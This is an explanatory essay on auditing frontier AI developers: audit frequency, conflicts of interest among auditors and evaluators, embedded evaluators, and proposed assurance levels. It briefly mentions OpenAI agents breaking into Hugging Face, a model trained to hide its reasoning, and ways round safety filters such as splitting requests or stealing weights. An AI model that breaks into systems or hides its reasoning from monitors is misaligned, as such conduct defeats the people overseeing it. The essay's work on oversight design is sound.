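Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a developer as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture, incident response and security in depth once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review of whether the controls operated and whether the decision was reasonable. Software would monitor the parts that change fastest, such as settings and the behaviour of the public service. A lead auditor would combine the evidence.

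On Anthropic's 2026 calendar, that would mean one or two deep reviews, at least 13 launch reviews, and automatic checks to detect changes such as October's new limit on web addresses. The launch reviews would be the hardest to staff, since three would have fallen between 22 September and 7 October.

Each finding would also state the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and the safety settings. When one of these fails, the finding is automatically downgraded until someone reviews it. For example, suppose the shop's agent runs on Claude Sonnet 5. In August the auditor reads 300 randomly chosen conversations in which the agent could have paid a refund, and all of them follow the policy. The auditor reports with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such conversations broke it, and attaches these conditions:

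- The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 5.
- The shop's settings force the agent to look up the order before it answers a refund request.
- The agent's instructions match a fingerprint printed in the report.
- The agent can pay no more than $200 without approval.
- The nightly test has raised no unexplained alarm.
- The date is before 28 February.

On 28 September, Anthropic launches Sonnet 5.5. The finding stands because the shop still uses the old model. On 12 October, the shop switches to the new model, so the first condition fails and the finding's public status changes from "current" to "under review". The agent's August record is as reliable as before, but readers can no longer assume it describes the agent they are dealing with.

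The second condition fails as well. Anthropic warns of five ways that code written for Sonnet 5 can break on Sonnet 5.5. One is that requests forcing the model to use a tool now return an error. To get the agent working again, the shop has to remove the setting that made it look up the order. The instructions still include this step, but the agent can now skip it. An auditor who only compared the two models' test scores could easily miss that the update removed this control.

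The shop repairs the control with ordinary software that blocks any refund unless the log shows a matching lookup. The auditor tries a few refunds without a lookup and confirms that the payment system rejects them. The auditor then runs the 500 test complaints on both models. The new model makes 13 mistakes and the old one makes 15, a difference well within chance. After two weeks, the shop has about 1,300 new conversations in which a refund was possible. The auditor spends ten hours reading 300 of them, finds no fault, and issues a new finding with new conditions.

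The shop has gone about two weeks without a current finding. In the meantime, it could have a person approve every refund, which would take about 22 hours a week at two minutes per conversation. It could also keep customers on the old model until the new one passes, but only while the old model is still available. Anthropic gave two months' notice before it withdrew Opus 4.1.

Anthropic's flaw ledger is a good model for recording such changes. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a withdrawn finding keeps its entry, and a security advisory listed in error stays visible with a line through it. An organization that treated audit findings the same way couldn't quietly delete the ones that had lapsed.

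It is hard to choose which changes should suspend a finding. If every edited sentence in the instructions counts, findings will be suspended most of the time and readers will stop paying attention. If only a new model name counts, the auditor will miss changes to prompts, tools and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. The shop also can't see most changes the developer makes, so several conditions would depend on the developer announcing its changes.

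### Would dashboards replace judgment?

People who distrust automated auditing worry that auditors will end up just monitoring a dashboard of passed checks. Software measures what is easy to measure, and a company that knows which metrics are tracked will work to improve those metrics. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

Anthropic's flaw dashboard shows how this could happen, even though the company explains its numbers in unusual detail. It gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, which a hurried reader might take to mean that 94.2% of the 37,966 candidates are real flaws. A person had to read the definitions to find that the rate covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms reviewed, and that it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also prioritises serious flaws for human-reviewed reports,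 so the reviewed candidates may not resemble the rest.

Software should take over only the checks that people could never do often enough, such as marking 500 complaints every night. Under Brundage and colleagues' design, people still interview staff, review decisions and investigate alarms, and the time they save on routine checks should let them do more of this work.

That is right in principle, but it works only if somebody protects the time. A company can easily install the monitoring and then cut the yearly visit, because the screen looks reassuring and the visit is expensive. The auditor should at least report how many alarms went off, how many are still unexplained, and how old the oldest of those is. The auditor could also test the people who watch the screen, by slipping 30 wrong answers into the shop's test results one night and seeing whether anyone calls in the morning.

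## Who pays the auditors, and who checks them?

People who rely on an audit report want a strict auditor, but the audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. An auditor who reports a serious fault may therefore lose the client. The fee is the most common cause of conflicts of interest, but there are others, as when AIUC both tests and insures the same AI agent.

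This can matter even when the auditor isn't corrupt. Many audit questions are close calls, such as whether a measured error rate of 9% is safely below a limit of 10%. An auditor who hopes to be rehired can settle each one in the client's favour without lying.

Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because a report from an auditor known to be lenient is worth little, even to the client. But concern for reputation only keeps auditors strict if outsiders eventually learn which reports were wrong. With company accounts they often do, because the company runs out of money. A hidden fault in a model may never become so obvious.

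### Enron and its auditor

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

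The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen could have survived losing Enron as a client. The Houston partners who ran the audit had far more to lose. A conflict of interest can therefore be serious even when the audit firm is too big to depend on one client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, moved the hiring of the auditor from managers to a committee of directors, and required the lead partner to hand the audit to someone else after five years. It also created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms, which had until then mostly reviewed each other. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so audit firms can't cut off its funding.

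### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and go through the work again. Their most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means that the firm signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* give the combined rates for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four":

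| Year of inspection | Inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms do worse. In 2025, inspectors found faults in 34% of the audits they examined at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% for the brokerage audits examined in 2025.

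Two decades after Enron, even with a supervisor and detailed standards, auditors still fail fairly often. These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds an error, and a weak audit can leave errors undiscovered.

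The fall to 8% is harder to interpret. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff describe it as part of a continued improvement in audit quality. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and he puts the odds of the overall drop being luck at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years.

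Kramer suspects that the supervisor has become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart this time, after all having the same date the year before. He admits he is speculating about a process that the law keeps secret. His calculation rules out luck but not other explanations for the fall in the rate, such as inspectors choosing easier audits.

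Enforcement has also weakened. The SEC and the PCAOB started 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). An investor can't tell from the 8% whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient.

### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors would report differently if the company didn't choose and pay them comes from a study of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting factories there had to get a yearly emissions audit from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves.

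The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group nothing changed. In the other, they changed the auditor's position in four ways:

1. Each factory got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random 20% of the measuring points and took the readings again. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
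4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The old system was largely a sham. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings were bunched just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit.

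Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new rules. They evidently already knew how to measure pollution, and had been reporting what the factories paying them wanted.

The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest change relative to the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harsh penalties for extreme cases.

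Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A fixed fee alone might even have made things worse, since an auditor whom nobody checks could skip the work and still be paid.

Central payment and back-checks would carry over to AI fairly easily. For a back-check, a second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model and compare the failure rates. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same job, but frontier AI has a handful of specialised groups, and one that tests whether models help with biological weapons can't simply take over from one that tests whether agents escape human control.

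Two other differences matter more. Gujarat's auditors measured dust by an established method, so the main problem was dishonesty. An honest auditor of a model can still get the wrong answer if the test is flawed, and a back-check that uses the same test will repeat the error. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories based on honest reports. More truthful reports about models may not change much if nobody has the power to act on them.

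### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies get through security audits, of faking much of the process (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). The writer, who claims to work for a company that was a Delve customer, alleges that Delve gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them.

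The accusation draws on a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a text analysis found nearly identical wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, down to the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports had identical auditor's conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the writer calls pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

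The repeated wording is not conclusive. Auditors use stock phrases in their opinions, so 259 clean opinions should look much alike, and the missing word proves only that people copied one template without reading it closely. A more damaging allegation is that some conclusions existed before the period they covered had ended. If true, those conclusions could not have been based on evidence from the whole period. The auditors' dated working papers would help show whether the allegation is true.

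According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. If this is accurate, spending the whole $6,000 on the penetration test would pay only $30 an hour and leave nothing for the two audits.

According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers used the same two audit firms over six months. Delve replies that customers are free to choose their auditor and that the firms in its network are widely used. But if most of an auditor's clients do come through one software company, the auditor has a strong conflict of interest even if every report is honest, because it could lose all those clients at once by displeasing that company.

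The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 work. The main check on it is the AICPA's peer review, in which another accounting firm looks at a sample of a firm's work, normally every three years. The AICPA has warned about templated SOC 2 reports and issued a peer-review alert on them. The alert should help reviewers recognise the problem, but a firm that works from templates could sign hundreds of reports between two reviews. The firm also hires its own reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by the company it audits.

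### Evaluators inside the company

Frontier developers also choose who examines them. Since September 2026, some have offered to let examiners work inside their companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

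Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But a bank can't choose its supervisors or end the arrangement, while Anthropic can do both with its evaluators. Even bank supervisors are prone to the "cultural capture" that Edwards fears. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Moving evaluators to a different company every few years would help, though they would need months to learn how each new company works.

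The other dispute is about redaction. Anthropic kept the right to black out information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but it can't black out a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects commercial and political motives to determine what is redacted.

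That concern soon looked justified. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that, in earlier talks, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then became more open. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six people from METR have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

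Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Suppose METR finds that a secret training method teaches a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic might redact the method, and METR could then tell readers that they are missing something important. This objection would be much like a financial auditor's qualified opinion, except that METR has seen the evidence and can't show it.

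Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Its work may be excellent, but readers can't be sure that Anthropic would have let it publish a harsher review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights afterwards.

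### Who pays the evaluators?

METR gets most of its funding from donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. It didn't charge OpenAI for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

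METR has still attracted substantial funding under this policy. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026).

Some critics question METR's independence even though it refuses the companies' money. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says its ban covers donations from employees, but a donor who owns shares in a developer could also gain from a mild report. Readers would need to know what METR's large donors own to judge how serious this potential conflict is.

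Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes a different view of payment. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in more established industries. This is reasonable, because donors can lose interest, and a check that developers need every year shouldn't depend on donations.

Anthropic also has an ordinary commercial arrangement with one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly because, it says, the work is urgent. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them and wants pooled or government sources to pay for them in the long run.

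On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter arguing that independent evaluators should not have other significant business with frontier developers or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies. The plan included training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

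A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole doesn't depend on the developer, since even $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron accounted for less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, and the concern is again the people whose own jobs depend on the client. Accenture has also combined consulting and examination for the same company, a practice Congress restricted after Enron.

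### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need employees of the companies they evaluate to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any company intellectual property.

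OpenAI, by contrast, says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI has not published the details.

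Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers may have broken a legitimate rule, or OpenAI may have used the rule as a pretext. It is also possible that nobody had made clear what the researchers were allowed to tell METR, so both sides believe their own account.

The effect on future evaluations may be much the same in each case. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. On 22 October METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, done with Redwood Research, so the relationship had not publicly ended, though part of that work probably took place before the dismissals.

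Financial auditors have more protection than AI evaluators, who mostly have only their contracts. US law forbids the officers of a listed company to coerce or mislead the auditor. Managers must also confirm in writing that they have handed over all the relevant records, so an employee who answers the auditor's questions is helping the company do what it promised. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator would also help, and so would a rule that the company must give its reasons to an outside arbiter before dismissing anyone for saying too much.

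### Which remedies would suit AI?

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each frontier developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million to $50 million per company on 2025 figures. Five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million a year, enough to support several organisations of METR's size.

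Control of the fund is the weak point. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers founded, should provide the initial money and an independent non-profit should run the fund. But if a developer can reduce its contribution after a harsh report, the fund will have the same conflict of interest as an auditor with one big client. A compulsory fee, like the one that pays for the PCAOB, would solve this.

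Random assignment would go further, since developers could no longer count on getting a lenient evaluator. But with so few qualified groups, reassigning the embedded teams at random would waste much of what each had learned about its company. It would be less wasteful to keep each embedded team in place for two or three years and have the fund pick a second group at random to recheck a fifth of its findings. The embedded team would then know that a group it hadn't chosen might repeat any of its tests.

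Cooling-off periods address a different temptation. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a reason to judge it leniently now. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm generally can't audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. In AI, it also matters that evaluators recruit from developers, because former employees may be unable to sell their shares for some time. A ban on working for any developer would drive people away from evaluation. It would be more practical to bar people from evaluating a company in which they still own shares, and from joining one they have just evaluated.

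Some states have begun to register AI auditors. Accreditation can show that an evaluator has the necessary skills, security and procedures, but it does little to prevent conflicts of interest, as Andersen had all the licences it needed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, wants the government to license and oversee evaluators. He told CNBC that without oversight they could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients.

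A supervisor like the PCAOB would be the most thorough remedy, because it could choose which audits to re-examine, read the auditor's working papers and punish bad work. But the PCAOB's recent history shows that a change of government can quickly leave a supervisor with less money and new leaders. An AI supervisor should at least publish how it selects audits for inspection and how many draft findings it later drops. If the PCAOB published both, investors would have a much better idea of what the fall to 8% means.

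All of these remedies need people who can do the work. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If it placed six people, as it has at Anthropic, inside each of five developers, it would have fewer than 20 left for everything else, including running the organisation. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with the developers for staff.

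More money may not help the independent groups. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year. If they recruit from the same small pool of people as the independent groups, the evaluators that a developer pays could grow and leave fewer people for those that refuse its money.

Some of the audit work doesn't need a frontier AI researcher, though. An ordinary accountant can check whether the last safety results arrived before or after somebody approved the release, and there are far more accountants than people who can interpret a model's internal activity.

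## What would an audit of a whole AI company involve?

An accountant who checks approval times and a researcher who studies a model's internal activity each examine a small part of an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine work like this into an audit of the whole company. They also propose a scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), indicating how much confidence readers should place in the result.

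A scale of this kind would be useful. NPR reports that in September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Such work could be anything from three weeks of sending questions to a model to several years of inspections.

### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look for harm that they can link directly to something a developer did or failed to do. They sort it into four categories:

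- **Intentional misuse**, as when criminals use a model to attack computers, build weapons or commit fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour**, as when an agent permanently deletes important files.
- **Information security**, which includes theft of a model's weights or customers' data, and sabotage of the model.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

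They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. Every incident fitted one of the list's categories, except those that didn't involve a frontier system (such as ones with self-driving cars) and those that did little harm. This is a fairly easy test to pass because the categories are so broad. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes in society, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI, which would be hard to measure in an audit of one company anyway.

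In each category, the auditor would check the company's claims, then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. These criteria have gaps. According to Brundage and colleagues, information security is the only category that company policies fully cover, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York don't cover social harms at all. An auditor would therefore have few criteria for judging whether a chatbot makes people too dependent on it.

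### Why testing the model isn't enough

Suppose an imaginary developer, Cedar, claims that its safeguards block requests for help with making nerve agents. An auditor tests Cedar's chatbot and finds that they do. Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", ways in which a correct finding like this can still mislead people about the company.

- The chatbot may be Cedar's best-behaved system. Cedar also has research models, internal tools and versions for particular customers, and one of these may lack the filter.
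- Someone may loosen the filter's settings a week later, so that the finding no longer holds.
- Parts that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. A user could split a recipe into ten innocent-looking questions and send them from ten accounts.
- A thief who copies the weights from a training computer can run the model with no filter at all. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

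The lead auditor would therefore examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance (who decides what, and how). Evidence about one often helps the auditor check another. For example, if engineers describe a habit of cutting corners, the auditor has a reason to trust Cedar's computing records less.

This argument is convincing about where the risk comes from, but a wider audit is harder to do well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. An auditor can calculate how often a chatbot refuses a given set of requests, with a margin of error. Nobody can calculate the safety of a company that way, so the overall conclusion would rest mainly on the auditor's judgment. The audit report should give readers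 both the measurements and the judgments, and make clear which is which.

### The four levels

The table shows what Brundage and colleagues propose. The last column gives their view as of January 2026, and their dates for the upper levels assume that serious investment would begin soon.

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Taken on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Yes |
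| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and the company's practices more broadly | Some view of the internals; samples of training logs; computing, incident and decision records; staff in several departments | Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Everything the company does | All models in full; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
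| AAL-4, very high | The same, including possible tampering with hardware | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; chips to take apart | Continuous | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. One of their first examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on whether its models might commit sabotage. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These might be defined as the developers that came within three months of the best available system in the past year.

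Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR seems to go beyond AAL-1, since six people from METR now work inside the company. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR can't see the design of the models, while an AAL-3 auditor may look at anything. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Several independent teams would inspect the company, and employees could earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing or theft. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need this level to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. AAL-4 is difficult partly because a small act, such as carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences.

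### One claim at each level

Cedar's claim about nerve agents shows what each step would add.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks on the chatbot and sends it 3,000 varied requests for help with nerve agents. The safeguards block all of them. When the auditor switches the filter off, the model answers many of the same requests, so the filter is clearly what blocks them. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand requests like these would get through on the system tested. The auditor has to rely on Cedar to say whether customers use that system.

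At AAL-2, the auditor compares outputs from the tested version with those of the public service and finds that they match. The auditor also reruns some of Cedar's own tests, reads its incident records, and asks staff how they approved the release. The auditor then picks five of Cedar's 20 systems at random to examine closely, and all five have the filter. The auditor can now report that, for those five systems, the safeguards work as Cedar described and Cedar followed its release procedure. But if exactly one of the 20 systems has no filter, a random sample of five had a 75% chance of missing it.

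At AAL-3, the auditor examines all 20 and finds the one without a filter, a version Cedar built for a chemicals company. In March, the monitoring software raises an alarm because an engineer has loosened the chatbot's filter after complaints from chemistry students. Cedar restores it nine days later. The auditor can report that the safeguards covered every known system that year except in these two cases, and that Cedar's computing records rule out another large model.

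Suppose Cedar secretly runs an unfiltered copy for a favoured customer and feeds false records to the monitoring software. An AAL-3 auditor could miss this. At AAL-4, signed records from the chips should reveal computing that Cedar's logs don't explain, so the auditor's conclusion would hold even if Cedar had tried hard to cheat.

Higher levels improve the evidence about Cedar's honesty more than they improve the tests. The tests do get better, because auditors have more time to attack the filter and can study the model's internals. But even an AAL-4 auditor could miss a way past the filter that nobody has thought of yet. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in the best safety techniques would remain at AAL-3. A high level is therefore mainly evidence that the company hid nothing important, and only partly evidence that its safeguards will hold.

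### Limited and reasonable assurance

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance" and say that AAL-2 corresponds to what accountants call reasonable assurance. The comparison is helpful, but the accountants' two grades differ only in the amount of work and the resulting confidence. On the AAL scale, as confidence rises, the auditor also examines more of the company and the audit would stand up better to deception.

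Confidence, scope and resistance to deception don't always go together. An auditor might spend a year on Cedar's chatbot, with full access to its internals, and never look at anything else. The finding would be very reliable, but its scope would be that of AAL-1, so no level would describe it well. The report could grade the three separately, though a single number is easier to write into a contract and customers are more likely to remember it.

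The two scales also differ on fraud. American financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether accidental or deliberate. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so AAL-2 provides less assurance than its accounting equivalent. In practice the gap may be smaller, because financial audits have a poor record of catching fraud.

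### Checking a company against its own rules

A cheaper option is to check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Most leading developers have one, and 12 companies had published theirs by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had also committed to having outsiders review whether they follow theirs.

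Suppose Cedar's framework requires its safety case, the documented argument that a model is safe enough, to stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues would turn this requirement into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". For example, Cedar might name two people to oversee the safety case, review possible threats every quarter, and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls, much as an accountant does for a SOC 2 report. The results are clear and fairly easy to check, but Cedar could pass every test even if any determined chemist could get around its filter.

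Reviewers could also rate how well developed each process is, on a scale from improvised to excellent. Companies would then have a reason to keep improving, but the audit would cost more, and few people use such scales to judge compliance.

Homewood and colleagues describe reviews of very different strength. In the lightest, a Big Four accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and public documents, and the company announces only that a review took place. Outsiders learn nothing they can rely on, so this isn't an audit in any useful sense. In the fullest, accountants and domain experts examine technical evidence every year, the company publishes a summary, and it delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. Using both kinds of reviewer makes sense, because accounting firms know how to run a review and specialist evaluators know frontier AI, but neither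 knows much about the other's field.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, starts from the developer's own testing and describes three roles for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work, for instance by checking whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or only skill at solving puzzles. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods. They can also supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks, which is useful but closer to contract work than to auditing.

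The forum and Brundage and colleagues agree that none of this replaces internal safety work. They are surely right, because Cedar's own engineers know its systems best and are there every day. They disagree about who should control the audit. The forum would let the developer decide its timing and depth, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something worrying. If Cedar can limit the audit to its chatbot, the auditors won't find the version without a filter.

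### Is it worth the money?

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These figures seem plausible, since a team of six embedded evaluators would cost $3 million a year if each cost $500,000 in pay, computing and overheads. But several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or sell related services, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have some reason to make audits look affordable.

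The fees hardly matter for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, and $1 million is less than 0.01% of that. A small company would find an audit harder to afford because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, some costs are the same whatever the scope. Managers have to negotiate terms, lawyers check what reviewers may see, and staff give interviews.

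AAL-1, the cheapest level, may also become expensive for a company that releases models often, because each audit covers one system and its conclusions go out of date quickly. Anthropic launched models on 13 dates between February and early November 2026. At the estimated prices, an AAL-1 audit for each date would have cost $3.9 million to $7.8 million, about as much as a year of AAL-3. Once continuous monitoring of the whole company is feasible, it could be better value for such a company than a new audit at every launch.

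### False comfort

An audit can also do harm if people trust it too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

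The worry that audits could protect companies is well founded. Brundage and colleagues say a good audit result could help clear a company in court, and they count this as a benefit. That is fair if the company was careful, and it gives developers a reason to accept audits, but it also gives them a reason to want easy ones. If Cedar passed an AAL-1 audit of its chatbot and someone then misused the unfiltered version, Cedar's lawyers would still cite the audit in its defense.

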